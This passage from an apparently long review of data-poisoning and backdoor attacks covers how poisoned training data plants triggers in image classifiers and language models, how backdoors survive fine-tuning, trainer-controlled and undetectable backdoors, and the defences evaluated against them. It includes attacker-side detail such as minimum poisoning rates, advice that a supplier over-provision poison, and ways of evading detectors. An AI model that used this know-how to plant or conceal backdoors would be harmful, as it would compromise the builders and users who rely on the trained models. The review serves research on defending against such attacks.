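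The convex polytope result also suggests a limit to the argument for counting poisoned examples. The attack became weaker even with 100 times as many poisoned images, because the clean data had grown too. A likely reason is that the attack targets an ordinary photograph, and training on similar clean photographs helps the model classify it correctly. A backdoor mostly avoids this problem because clean data rarely contains its trigger.

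More poison didn't always help, even when the dataset stayed the same size. In a test with 2,500 images and a network the attacker knew, raising the number of poisoned images from 25 to 250 increased feature collision's success rate from 22% to 93%, but the clean-label backdoor's stayed between 1% and 5%.

In newer work, Feng and colleagues list the lowest poisoning rate at which each of ten image backdoors exceeded 90% success. The rates range from 10% down to 0.01% or less, with the lowest for their own attack. They give 7% for blending a faint pattern into images, although Chen and colleagues had succeeded with about 0.02% on a different dataset and with a stronger pattern at test time. Published minimums like these depend on the dataset and training method as well as the attack, so a supplier can't assume they will hold for other datasets or training methods.

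Some standard attacks also fail at low poisoning rates in newer kinds of model. In *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026), three image backdoors had no success at a rate of 0.1% against LLaVA-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures. The experiment didn't vary the dataset's size, so a larger dataset poisoned at the same rate might have given a different result.

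The builder's step size matters for language models too. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 1,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90 as they cut the step size sixteenfold. The order of the data also mattered. With a constant step size, 100 poisoned examples at the end of Llama's fine-tuning were enough, but 20 were not. When the step size shrank during training, as it often does in practice, poison at the end was ineffective. A supplier's poison works best if the builder shuffles all the data together, as most builders do.

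Results vary by chance even when all these choices are the same. In one setting that Pallakonda and colleagues tested near the threshold, four runs differed only in their seeds. Their final training losses were within 0.007 of each other, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. A supplier would therefore want to provide well over the minimum amount of poison, which makes it easier to find. If the slice described above contained 1,000 poisoned documents instead of 250, a reviewer would need to read about 460 documents, rather than 1,850, for a 95% chance of seeing a poisoned one.

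## What does access before or during training give that later access does not?

Suppose three attackers want the classifier in the running example to call a truck a "bird". An outsider can alter only the photographs it submits to the finished model. The supplier can alter the training data. A dishonest trainer, such as a cloud service the builder pays to run the training, is a training-control attacker and can alter everything up to the finished model.

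### Finding a weakness or making one

The white square is little use to the outsider, because an unpoisoned model has not learned to connect it with birds. The outsider has to find a weakness the model already has. This means finding an adversarial example, an input with a small change that makes a finished model give the wrong answer. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways to search for one. An attacker who has the model's parameters can calculate what to change, while one who lacks them can submit many versions of a photograph and use the answers as a guide. An adversarial example for one model often works on others trained for the same task, so the outsider can also use its own model for the search.

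The linear example from the section on clean accuracy shows the difference. With the unpoisoned model 4u, the outsider has to raise u above zero, which means making the truck look like a bird to the model. With the poisoned model 4u + 9t, adding the square is enough. (In a real network, the outsider can spread the change thinly over thousands of pixels, so a person may not notice it.)

An adversarial change usually works on only one photograph, while the white square works on almost any. Universal adversarial patches are single patterns that fool a model on many inputs. Gao and colleagues compare them to a "ghost" backdoor, because even a clean model can have one. But the pattern depends on the model, and the outsider has to use whatever the search finds, while a supplier can choose a trigger that is convenient to carry, such as a pair of sunglasses or a blue cup. Gao and colleagues add that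 triggers usually succeed more often than universal patches, especially when the attacker wants a particular wrong answer.

The outsider's one advantage is that it can test its photographs on the model it wants to fool. The supplier has to choose a trigger before the model exists and may never find out whether the model learned it.

Every copy of the model has both kinds of weakness, but they differ when somebody trains a new model. A new model trained on the same poisoned dataset will probably have the same backdoor, even if it uses a different network, while an adversarial example found on the first model may or may not work on the new one. A model trained from scratch on clean data won't have the backdoor, but it will almost certainly have adversarial examples of its own.

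### Whether a backdoor survives later training

Builders often train a language model further on data that the supplier never touched. In the linear example, clean photographs don't affect the weight on t, so further training on them wouldn't remove the backdoor unless a penalty on large weights gradually shrank that weight. In a real network, the backdoor shares parameters with everything else the model does, so later training can disturb it.

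Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested whether the effects of poisoned pre-training data survive later training on clean data. They trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens. The attacker could add documents making up 0.1% of the data but could not control the order of the documents or the later training. The researchers then turned the models into chatbots with clean data, training them first on good answers and then to prefer the better of two answers. They called an attack persistent if the chatbot behaved measurably differently from one without poisoned pre-training data.

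Three of the four attacks met this standard, to different degrees. One made the chatbot produce gibberish after a trigger for up to 100% of prompts. It still worked when only 0.001% of the data, or a million tokens, was poisoned. Another used a trigger to make the chatbot repeat its prompt, which could reveal confidential instructions. In models with more than a billion parameters, this trigger extracted more of the prompt than a handwritten request did from unpoisoned models. The third had no trigger and biased the chatbot's answers to comparisons, such as which of two companies makes better printers.

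The fourth attack was meant to make the chatbot comply with harmful requests, but the poisoned models were no less safe than the clean ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that safety training overwrote this backdoor. They contrast this result with the "sleeper agents" study by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in which backdoors survived safety training but were planted after pre-training, through fine-tuning.

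Another possible explanation, which Zhang and colleagues also raise, is that the models weren't capable enough to learn the behaviour, since the trigger still changed the chatbot's answers, but often into incoherent text. The models had trained on only about 5% of the data in a full run of the same kind. The researchers also found it hard to measure most of the attacks before the chatbot training, because a model fresh from pre-training doesn't hold conversations. The experiment therefore can't show whether safety training removed this backdoor or pre-training never properly planted it.

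In the more recent experiments by Hu and colleagues, a builder who tested the model before fine-tuning could also have concluded that it was safe. The backdoor, which made an agent run an attacker's command, rarely worked straight after pre-training. It appeared after the first stage of clean fine-tuning, which taught the model the conversation format. Unpoisoned models did not produce the command at any stage, so the poison must have been responsible.

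How the poison was written made a large difference to whether it survived. In the largest model, the file-path trigger had a final success rate of 92.7% when the poison was written as ordinary prose, but only 3.2% when it was written as imitation conversations, the form that Zhang and colleagues had used. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations can replace a learned way of responding without correcting a "fact" that the model learned from prose. This is only a hypothesis, and gibberish survived very well in conversation form, so a simple behaviour may not need to be taught in prose to survive.

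Neither study shows that every backdoor lasts, and clean fine-tuning nearly eliminated one that Souly and colleagues planted. Hu and colleagues note that many builders now add a middle training phase that gives more weight to high-quality data, and nobody knows how this affects poison from pre-training.

Retraining a model may also disable a backdoor's original trigger but leave other triggers that work. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, trained image classifiers on poisoned data and then applied defences that retrain the model. Even when these defences cut the original trigger's success rate to the level of random guessing, other patterns still succeeded more than 90% of the time. They found these patterns by searching for changes that moved a photograph's features in the same direction as the original trigger did.

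That search requires the original trigger, but a standard method for finding adversarial examples worked about as well without it. The high success rates are weak evidence by themselves, since the standard method can also fool clean models. Abad and colleagues therefore checked the direction of the changes and found that both searches could lead to the same region of feature space. If this holds more widely, a supplier's poison may help outsiders attack the model even if they don't know about the poison.

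### What control of the training run adds

A dishonest trainer can also alter the loss, the code, the order of the examples and the finished weights. Of these, a dataset supplier can alter only the order in which it delivers the examples.

An attacker who controls the loss can give the poisoned photographs any weight in it. In the running example, they have a weight of only about 0.01 in the total loss, and the supplier can raise it only by poisoning more photographs. An attacker who controls the training code could also have it add the square to photographs as it loads them, so a reviewer who opened every file in the dataset would find nothing wrong.

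An attacker can do this without running the training. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, by Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, describes earlier work in which the attacker contaminates the training code without access to the training data. Gao and colleagues point out that builders rely on shared software packages that are hard to check, so an attack on the code could affect more victims than any other kind of attack.

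The order of the examples matters because training updates the parameters after each small batch. Starting from parameters θ₁ and taking N steps of size η gives approximately

$$\theta_{N+1} \approx \theta_1 - \eta\sum_{j=1}^{N} g_j + \eta^2\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{k<j} H_j\, g_k$$

where g is a batch's gradient and H its curvature, both measured at θ₁. The first sum is the same in any order. The second combines each batch with the batches before it, so it changes when the order does.

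In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) attacked training by reordering the data, without altering any photograph or label. Changing the order of whole batches lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 test photographs from 90.51% to about 79%. When they rearranged individual photographs according to how badly a stand-in model classified them, the model being trained did little better than guessing in nearly every pass through the data after the first.

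An attacker who controls only the order of the training data can also plant a backdoor. The attacker works out how a batch of poisoned photographs would change the model's parameters, then looks for genuine photographs that would together produce a similar change. The trigger worked 91% of the time on average when the attacker could see the model and 68% when it couldn't, though results varied widely between runs. Ordinary poisoned data achieved 99%. Reordering was less effective, but it left nothing in the dataset for a reviewer to find.

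A supplier can sort its files before delivery, but the builder can undo this by shuffling them. Shumailov and colleagues assume an attacker who acts through the disk, the storage system or the software that picks the batches. A supplier who streamed data directly into the training run might have similar control over the order, but would be doing more than supplying a dataset.

Someone who controls the finished weights can add a backdoor without any training. Hong and colleagues edited the parameters of trained networks by hand, so that neurons with little effect on ordinary answers responded to the trigger and raised the score of the attacker's chosen class. They didn't need the training data, because about 100 similar samples were enough to choose the neurons. Across four datasets, the trigger worked at least 96% of the time and clean accuracy fell by less than 3%.

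Hong and colleagues could also prepare the backdoor to survive later training. They adjusted the altered neurons to be nearly inactive on clean inputs, so fine-tuning on clean data would hardly change the weights leading into them. The weight on t survives in the linear example for the same reason, but Hong and colleagues could arrange this and check the result, which a supplier can't do.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

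Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest trainer can sometimes hide a backdoor from every practical test. In their example, a bank pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company returns a working classifier but keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the classifier's answer on any application by changing the application slightly.

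Let h be an honestly trained classifier and h̃ one with a backdoor. A test A takes a classifier and outputs 1 if it suspects a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test that runs in a reasonable time,

$$\big|\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1] - \Pr[A(h)=1]\big| \le \text{negl}(n)$$

Here n measures the size of the problem, and negl(n) is a quantity that shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial in n. A test runs in "reasonable time" if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in n. The two main results differ in what the tester can see.

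In the more general result, the tester can submit inputs and see the answers but can't look inside the model. The result applies to any training procedure, provided that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, as much of modern cryptography assumes. The trainer adds a part to the model that checks each input for a digital signature and changes the answer when it finds a valid one. Only someone with the key can produce a valid signature, so a tester without it has almost no chance of finding an input that triggers the backdoor. By contrast, anyone who happens to try a white square will find the backdoor in the running example.

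This backdoor can also survive any amount of later training by gradient descent, the usual method. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild a network so that it gives the same answers but gradient descent never changes it. They don't claim to hide the signature check from someone who examines the weights.

The other result covers a tester who has all the weights and the training data, but only for certain simple models with one hidden layer of random weights, where training adjusts only the layer after it. The trainer follows the prescribed procedure on the prescribed data and cheats only when generating the random weights. For one type of network, detecting this would require solving problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are hard. For another, the proof relies on the difficulty of a statistical problem called sparse PCA.

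The proof doesn't extend to ordinary deep networks, in which training adjusts every layer. It is also not known whether these hidden backdoors would survive further training. They are easier to copy because the attacker adds the same key to every input, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change can work out the key.

Neither result applies to a dataset supplier, because the builder in the running example draws its own random numbers and decides what goes into the network. Goldwasser and colleagues say, without proving it, that data poisoning would probably not be undetectable in their sense, because existing statistical tests can find traces of it. A particular builder may still miss a backdoor that some test could detect.

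### Which results carry over

Li and colleagues describe three scenarios, in which a third party supplies a dataset, a training platform or a finished model. With each successive scenario, the attacker has more control and the defender has less. Li and colleagues infer that an attack designed for an earlier scenario can also happen in a later one, and that a defence designed for a later scenario can also be used in an earlier one.

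The claim about attacks is correct about what the attacker can do. A dishonest platform can put white squares on 500 photographs, change their labels and then train normally. But the attack may be less successful on a platform, because the customer supplied the original data and still has a clean copy to test or retrain with. Someone who publishes a finished model faces a similar problem if the user fine-tunes it.

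The claim also depends on each attacker keeping all the powers of the one before. Attackers who control only the code or the order of the examples don't fit this pattern, because they have more influence over training than a supplier does but can't relabel photographs in the dataset.

The claim about defences is less reliable, because Li and colleagues compare defenders by what they control, not by what data they have. A user of a finished model and a builder who trained on a supplier's data can both process each photograph before giving it to the model. Li and colleagues also suggest that a platform's customer could fine-tune the model on a small clean dataset. A builder who got every photograph from the supplier has just as much control over the model, but may have no clean photographs to use.

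It doesn't follow that a supplier can do whatever a dishonest trainer can. For the same builder, let 𝒜 be the set of attacks available to each attacker and S(a) the success rate of attack a. Since the trainer can do everything the supplier can,

$$\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{supplier}}} S(a) \;\le\; \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{trainer}}} S(a)$$

If an experiment shows that a trainer can achieve a 99% attack success rate, the highest rate a supplier can achieve could still be anything from 0 to 100%. The fact that a supplier can do no better than a trainer is more useful to a defender. A defence that held every possible attack by a trainer below 5% would hold a supplier below 5% too, as long as the builder could use it. Any such conclusion from an experiment is tentative, because an experiment can only test some of those attacks.

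The handcrafted-weights attack of Hong and colleagues, for example, does not show how well a supplier could do, because every step changes the model directly. *Impart* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is a less clear case. It assumes a dishonest platform that can change both the dataset and the training schedule, but its attack consists of training a stand-in model, using it to alter images, changing their labels and training the victim's model on the result. A supplier of the whole dataset could do every step except the last, which the builder would do. The attack might therefore work for a supplier, but showing this would take a test in which the builder chose the training schedule.

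## What can the model builder do about it?

Once the data arrives, the builder in the running example has all 50,000 photographs and controls how they are used. It can screen the data before training, change how training works, test and repair the finished model, and check the inputs that customers send. A defender who has only the finished weights can do only the last two. The builder doesn't know whether the data contains any poison, so it needs defences that do little harm when the data is clean.

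### Before training

In May 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in several countries published an information sheet, *AI Data Security*. It advises organisations to use reliable sources, track provenance (where each example came from and who has handled it since), and protect data with digital signatures and cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints that change whenever a file changes. It also advises data buyers to consider asking suppliers to certify that their data is free of known compromises. NIST's 2025 taxonomy also recommends that dataset providers publish hashes and that users check them after downloading.

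A matching hash shows that nobody has altered the files since the supplier computed it. This protects against an intruder who tampers with a download, but not against a supplier who added the white squares before computing the hash. A certificate also depends on the supplier's honesty. Provenance records become more useful once the builder finds a poisoned photograph, because the builder can then trace the supplier and check the rest of that supplier's data. A defence can also use information about who contributed what, as Dawson and colleagues propose.

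To find the poisoned photographs in the first place, the builder has to examine the data. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed a method for a builder who trains on data from an outside source. It uses the features that a network computes from each photograph, and works as follows:

1. The builder trains a first network on all the data, poison included.
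2. For each class, it collects the features of every photograph with that label and subtracts the class average.
3. It finds the direction v in which these features vary most.
4. It gives each photograph an outlier score, removes those with the highest scores, and trains a new network from scratch on the rest.

The outlier score of photograph i is

$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \hat R)\cdot v\big)^2$$

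where R gives the features and R̂ is their average over the class. In the class "bird", 500 photographs have a square and 5,000 don't. The network has learned to respond strongly to the square, so the two groups' features have different averages, and the line between those averages tends to be the direction of greatest variation. The same calculation on raw pixels failed in their tests, because ordinary differences between photographs hid the trigger.

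Tran and colleagues also proved when the method is sure to work. Let ε be the poisoned share of the class and σ² an upper limit on how much either group varies in any direction. A single cut-off along v will misplace less than a fraction ε of each group if the averages μ satisfy

$$\lVert \mu_{\text{clean}} - \mu_{\text{poisoned}} \rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

For the guarantee to hold, the averages must be at least 8.1σ apart with 500 poisoned photographs among 5,500, and about 25σ apart with 50 among 5,050. The condition is therefore harder to meet when the supplier poisons fewer photographs. Even when it is met, the guarantee allows up to about 45 of the 500 to be missed.

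In the 2018 experiments on CIFAR-10, 250 poisoned images were enough to make the model misclassify about 90% of triggered images, while clean accuracy stayed at 92–93%. After the method removed suspect images and the model was retrained, the misclassification rate was within one percentage point of a clean model's. The builder must set an upper limit on the number of poisoned images, and the method removes 1.5 times that number from every class. With a limit of 500, it would discard 7,500 photographs from the running example, and at least 7,000 of them would be clean.

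The method did worse in later tests. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) applied it to a class of 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, with the poisoned class already identified. The method flagged 135 images per test, but in most tests none of them was poisoned. Picking 135 at random would have caught about 17 poisoned images, so the poisoned images were apparently closer to the middle of the class than many clean ones.

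*Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2024) tested the defense against seven attacks on CIFAR-10, one at a time. It lowered the average attack success rate from 79.20% to 21.69%, while clean accuracy fell only from 91.89% to 91.13%. But it largely failed against a four-pixel patch on 1% of the images, the attack closest to the running example, lowering the success rate only from 92.93% to 88.62%.

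Researchers have kept working on detectors of this kind. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) re-examines the method for models of program code, where every attack tested succeeded 100% of the time, even at a 1% poisoning rate. *RPP* (2026) proposes a detector with a mathematical guarantee for datasets whose classes differ in size. *SCR* (2026) compares its own detector with eight others and counts a detector as failed if it catches less than 80% of the poisoned examples. That threshold may be too low, because catching 80% would leave 100 of the 500 white squares in the data, and Yang and colleagues needed only 20 images for their checkerboard trigger.

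Screening text is no easier. *Malice in Agentland* found that off-the-shelf guardrails, which filter harmful content, were insufficient to screen out poisoned records of AI agents' work. Testing the trained agents on ordinary tasks didn't reveal the problem either.

### During training

The builder can also train on all the data and try to keep the backdoor out of the final model. In their August 2026 paper, Zhu and colleagues turned the two-branch experiment described earlier into a defence. The small second branch is a decoy that learns the backdoor, and the builder discards it at the end.

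Without added constraints, the main branch eventually learns the backdoor too, so the method has to keep the two branches from learning the same features. It trains both normally for the first pass through the data. After that, it adds penalties to the loss when the branches compute similar features or give similar answers. Two more loss terms compare each branch's features with class averages from the previous pass. They encourage the decoy to keep developing the features it has already begun to learn and discourage the main branch from learning them.

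The method also decides, for each photograph, how much each branch contributes to the prediction. The main branch's weight is

$$w_{\text{main}} = \frac{E_{\text{main}}}{E_{\text{main}} + E_{\text{decoy}}}$$

where E is the entropy of a branch's answer, a measure of how unsure it is. The less certain branch therefore gets more weight. This looks backwards, but the decoy also picks up some easy clean photographs early on, and the rule gives the main branch a chance to learn them. With equal fixed weights, the *BadNets* attack failed completely but clean accuracy was only 82.22%. With weights of 0.9 for the main branch and 0.1 for the decoy, clean accuracy was 88.71% but the attack succeeded 92.28% of the time.

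The full method reduced the *BadNets* attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 99.93% to 0%, and clean accuracy from 90.46% to 89.85%. Across ten attacks, clean accuracy averaged 89.40%, compared with 89.78% without a defence, and success rates were below or close to 1%. On unpoisoned data, the method lowered accuracy by 0.82 percentage points. Anti-backdoor learning, an older defence that treats quickly learned examples as suspicious, lowered accuracy on the same data from 91.19% to 70.35%.

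An attack success rate of 0% means only that the model no longer gives the attacker's answer. The model might stop labelling a truck with a white square as a "bird" but give it another wrong label. In one poisoned example that Zhu and colleagues examined, the main branch was almost certain of a different incorrect class.

The tests also included three attackers who knew about the defence, the network's architecture and the clean data. They optimised their triggers to get past the decoy, but none achieved a success rate above 1.90%. The triggers worked on the attackers' own models but not on a network with different random starting parameters, which the builder chooses.

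The defense's weakness is its sensitivity to the decoy's size. Against WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the image, the standard two-block decoy held the attack's success rate to 1.33%, but the rate was 81.71% with one block and 80.41% with three. Zhu and colleagues suggest adjusting the decoy when new attacks appear, but a builder who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which size works.

MeCa, the defence by Pu and colleagues, also needs no trusted set. They found that small disturbances change a backdoored model's answers less often on poisoned photographs than on clean ones. The builder first picks out a few photographs on which the model's answers change easily, since these are probably clean. The builder then trains the model to forget these and relearn the rest. The resulting model is bad at recognising birds and trucks but still answers "bird" when a photograph contains a square.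 If it gets a photograph's label wrong, the photograph is probably clean. The builder trains a new model on the photographs identified as clean, then corrects the labels of the others and fine-tunes the new model on them. Across eight attacks, Pu and colleagues report an average attack success rate of almost 0.00% with negligible loss of accuracy.

*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) uses a deliberately backdoored model in a similar way. Poisoned examples usually have low losses, but so do some clean ones, so a fixed cut-off can't separate them. The method instead starts with the half of the data with the lowest losses. If all 500 poisoned photographs are in that half, the poisoning rate doubles to 2%. Training on that half then strengthens the backdoor and makes the poisoned photographs easier to identify.

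But poison isn't always easy to learn. Alex and colleagues found that images blended with random noise were substantially harder to learn than ordinary images when there were few of them, and easier when there were many. A method that flags only quickly learned examples could therefore miss a small number of these blended images.

### After training

A builder that has already trained a model can try to work out the trigger. Neural Cleanse, a well-known method for this, takes each class in turn and searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign every photograph to that class. If the trigger for "bird" is a small square, adding that square is enough to turn any photograph into a "bird", while a class with no trigger, such as "truck", should need a large change. The method flags any class whose change is much smaller than the median. In the version that Alex and colleagues tested,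 the builder then finds the neurons that respond to the recovered trigger, removes the training images that activate them strongly, and retrains the model.

Neural Cleanse's results depended heavily on the dataset. On traffic signs, it lowered the patch attack's success rate from 90.37% to 0.36%, and clean accuracy from 97.02% to 94.83%. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the success rate of the same kind of attack only from 92.93% to 91.91%.

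A builder who knows the trigger can also repair the model without retraining it from scratch. Abad and colleagues added the trigger to photographs, labelled them correctly and trained the model a little more on them. They also tested two published repair methods. Neural attention distillation trains the backdoored model to focus on the same parts of an image as a clean "teacher" model. BAN fine-tunes the model while disturbing its neurons, because when neurons are disturbed, the backdoor ones tend to push the model's answers towards the attacker's class.

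After the two published repairs, the original triggers worked 8% to 21% of the time on CIFAR-10, where random guessing gives 10%. Alternative triggers, which Abad and colleagues found by searching for other patterns, worked 63% to 87% of the time. The paper's introduction gives a figure above 90%, but even these lower rates are far too high for a repaired model.

When the researchers tried to repair the models by training against the alternative patterns, three of the four backdoors on CIFAR-10 still had success rates above 95%, both for the patterns used in the repair and for newly found ones.

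The paper doesn't report how often the same search fools an unpoisoned model, so it's hard to tell how much of this success is due to the backdoor rather than to ordinary adversarial examples. The alternatives are also less convenient than a white square, because the attacker has to use the model to compute a new one for each photograph. A supplier who never sees the model can't do that directly.

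The experiment also gave the defenses favorable conditions. BAN had clean data equal to 5% of the training set, and the teacher for neural attention distillation had trained on the entire unpoisoned dataset. A builder with such a teacher could use it instead of the backdoored model. A builder without one may do better to filter the data and train again from scratch, because a new model doesn't inherit any part of the backdoor that the repair failed to remove.

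### At run time

The last chance to stop an attack is when the triggered photograph arrives. The network may label both a truck with a white square and a real bird as "bird", but its internal features for the two images can differ, and some detectors compare those features. A filter that looks for one known trigger is less useful because, as Abad and colleagues point out, other triggers can look quite different.

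False alarms are a problem when attacks are rare. Suppose one input in 10,000 contains the trigger, and a detector catches 99% of these but flags 1% of clean inputs. In a million inputs, it would flag 99 triggered ones and about 10,000 clean ones, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be real.

### Several backdoors in one dataset

A builder who collects data from many places could receive poisoned data from several suppliers who don't know about each other. Alex and colleagues put seven attacks into CIFAR-10 at once, each aimed at a different class, with about 8% of the images poisoned in total. The model learned all seven to some degree and still had a clean accuracy of 91.76%. The researchers also put six attacks into GTSRB, the traffic-sign dataset. The table gives the average attack success rate after each defence.

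| Defence | CIFAR-10, one attack at a time | CIFAR-10, seven together | GTSRB, one attack at a time | GTSRB, six together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.20% | 81.12% | 74.41% | 89.24% |
| Neural Cleanse | 55.58% | 81.12% | 9.72% | 89.24% |
| Spectral signatures | 21.69% | 46.36% | 50.87% | 80.79% |
| Anti-backdoor learning | 81.34% | 63.87% | 45.45% | 86.20% |
| BaDLoss | 4.02% | 7.98% | 32.70% | 10.29% |

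Neural Cleanse was the best of these on GTSRB when there was one attack but had no effect when there were six. Alex and colleagues explain that when enough classes have a backdoor, the median change is small too, so none of them stands out. This makes sense for CIFAR-10, where seven of the ten classes were targets, but it doesn't explain the failure on GTSRB, where only six of 43 were.

BaDLoss, the paper's own defence, needs a trusted set of 250 examples. The builder trains a model for 30 passes over the data and records the loss of every example after each pass. The builder then compares each example's record with the 50 most similar records from the trusted set, discards the 40% of examples whose records differ most, and trains again on the rest. This catches examples that the model learns unusually slowly or unusually fast.

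BaDLoss discards a lot of clean data. Of the 20,000 CIFAR-10 images it removes, at least 16,000 must be clean, since only about 4,000 are poisoned. Clean accuracy fell to 88.43% with seven attacks and averaged 85.05% with one. Alex and colleagues warn that rare classes may suffer most. BaDLoss also failed to stop some attacks, including one on GTSRB that still succeeded 49.32% of the time.

One attack can make another more effective. On GTSRB, a single-pixel trigger worked 1% of the time by itself and 93.11% of the time alongside the other five attacks. The researchers suspect that another attack's patch, in the same corner, trained the network to respond to that area. If so, a supplier whose own attack is too weak could succeed because someone else also poisoned the data.

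The table doesn't cover the decoy method or MeCa. Zhu and colleagues tested their ten attacks one at a time, so it is still unknown whether a single small branch can absorb several backdoors at once.

### Why every defence needs an assumption

Suppose 1,000 correctly labeled bird photographs have a white square in the corner. A supplier may have added the squares, or a wildlife camera may stamp one on every picture. If the files are identical in both cases, a program that checks only the files has to call both sets poisoned or both clean, and it will be wrong about one of them.

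Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that this problem is general, because a trigger can't be distinguished from the data's natural features without assumptions about the data or the attack. Methods from robust statistics can find tampered data when the clean data follows a known pattern, such as a bell curve, but nobody has a comparable description of natural photographs.

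They give examples, though not a formal proof. In one, they pasted hats onto cats in ImageNet and left the labels alone. The altered pictures were fairly plausible, and the trained model was more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared on something else. In another, they left the training data unchanged and added a tennis ball to pictures of other things. An ordinary ImageNet model already tended to predict "tennis ball" for these pictures. An attacker could use that tendency as a backdoor, but there would be no poisoned examples to find.

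The argument doesn't make defence hopeless, but it does mean that each method works only while its assumption holds.

| Defence | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Hashes and signatures | The data was clean when the supplier signed it |
| Spectral signatures | Poisoned examples have clearly different features from clean ones with the same label |
| Decoy branch | A small branch can learn the backdoor early, before the main branch does |
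| MeCa | The model's answers on poisoned examples are harder to disturb |
| Neural Cleanse | The trigger is a small change, and few classes have one |
| Repair using a known trigger | Breaking the link between that trigger and its label removes the whole backdoor |
| BaDLoss | The model learns poisoned examples at a different pace from trusted ones |
| Run-time detection | Triggered inputs look unusual to the detector |

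A supplier who knows how the defence works can design poisoned examples to evade it. BaDLoss assumes that poisoned examples differ from clean ones in how easy they are to learn, and Alex and colleagues accept that an attacker could get past it by removing that difference.

Some defences make assumptions about the clean data instead. Khaddaj and colleagues discuss a method by Levine and Feizi that combines many models and guarantees that a limited number of altered examples can't change the answer. It works if the features the model needs appear in more examples than the attacker can alter. Real datasets often contain useful features that occur only a few times, so the guarantee covers only small attacks unless the builder accepts lower accuracy.

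Khaddaj and colleagues propose their own assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define the strength of a feature as

$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

where g(k) is the model's average performance on examples with the feature when exactly k training examples contain it. A feature is strong if one more example makes a large difference. To illustrate this for a red square on 1% of CIFAR-10, they trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. Their practical algorithm uses an approximation, then removes the examples that contain the strongest feature.

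The argument for the assumption is that if some natural feature were stronger than the trigger, an attacker could use that feature as a better trigger, so a defender would have no reason to single out the weaker one. But a builder does have a reason, because it wants the model to recognise birds by their beaks, however strong that feature is, and not by white squares. A program can't learn this preference from the photographs alone, but a person who knows the task can apply it once a detector has grouped the suspicious photographs. Someone who sees 500 photographs of trucks, ships and frogs, all with the same white square and all labelled "bird", can tell that something is wrong without a theory of natural images.

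## How often do real projects meet these conditions?

In the running example, one supplier provides all 50,000 photographs, the builder trains on them, and strangers can submit pictures to the finished model. A real project may meet only some of these conditions. It might use little outside data, get its data from many suppliers, or give outsiders no access to the finished model.

### What practitioners say about their data

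*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 271 people who work with AI in industry, recruited between April and July 2023 through social media, professional chat groups and personal contacts. The questionnaire was anonymous, and anyone with several projects answered for only one. About half the participants (51.7%) had models in production.

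Of the 271 respondents, 71.6% said outsiders could not access their training data, and 6.6% (about 18 people) said outsiders could. A backdoor usually requires access to both the training data and the inputs of the deployed model, and only 4.7% (about 13 people) gave outsiders both. Grosse and colleagues conclude that few projects are exposed to backdoors.

These figures are weak evidence about suppliers because the question was about access to the training data. Participants chose whether their data was "accessible to 3rd party", "under access control" or "not accessible at all". A builder who bought every photograph from one firm and then locked the files away could truthfully choose the last answer. A builder who published its dataset could choose the first, although nobody who downloads a copy can change the original.

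The 71.6% also seems to combine two answers. It amounts to 194 of 271 people, but the percentages Grosse and colleagues give for the group with inaccessible data fit a group of 121. The other 73 probably answered "under access control", which could describe a project where an outside labelling firm has a login.

Participants were also asked how much of their training data came from public sources such as the internet. Of all participants, 30.3% said none and 20.7% gave no answer, so up to half used some public data. Even in the group with inaccessible data, at least 42% got 1% or more of it from public sources, which means strangers created part of the data even though the builders control who can open the finished dataset.

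No question covered data that builders had bought or labels from an outside firm. The true share of projects exposed to a supplier could therefore be higher or lower than 6.6%. To estimate it, a survey would need questions about how many examples each outside party provided or labelled, and who checked them.

About four in ten participants let outsiders query the model, so a supplier who had already planted a backdoor could often submit a file containing the trigger like any other customer. Almost half (48.1%) fine-tuned models that someone else had trained, and only 24.3% used no outside models. An outside model may have been trained on poisoned data, so participants who used one could be affected even if they had never dealt with the supplier.

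Grosse and colleagues put the margin of error at around 6%, but this assumes a random sample, and theirs consisted of English-speaking volunteers, mostly from Europe and North America. Even with a random sample of 271, the 6.6% figure would have a range of about 4% to 10%. The answers are also more than three years old.

### How much of the data an attacker could reach

Grosse and colleagues compared their results with 32 backdoor papers from the survey by Cinà and colleagues. The attacker altered 10% to 30% of the training data in 20 of the papers and less than 10% in the other 12. Among the practitioners, 10% to 30% was the least common range for the share of public data, and an estimated 10.7% of them or fewer fell within it.

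Part of this result comes from the form's answer options, which went from "10%–15%" straight to "25%–50%", so nobody could report that 20% of their data was public. Grosse and colleagues mark the figure as an estimate for this reason, but the gap still makes it hard to tell how rare the middle range is.

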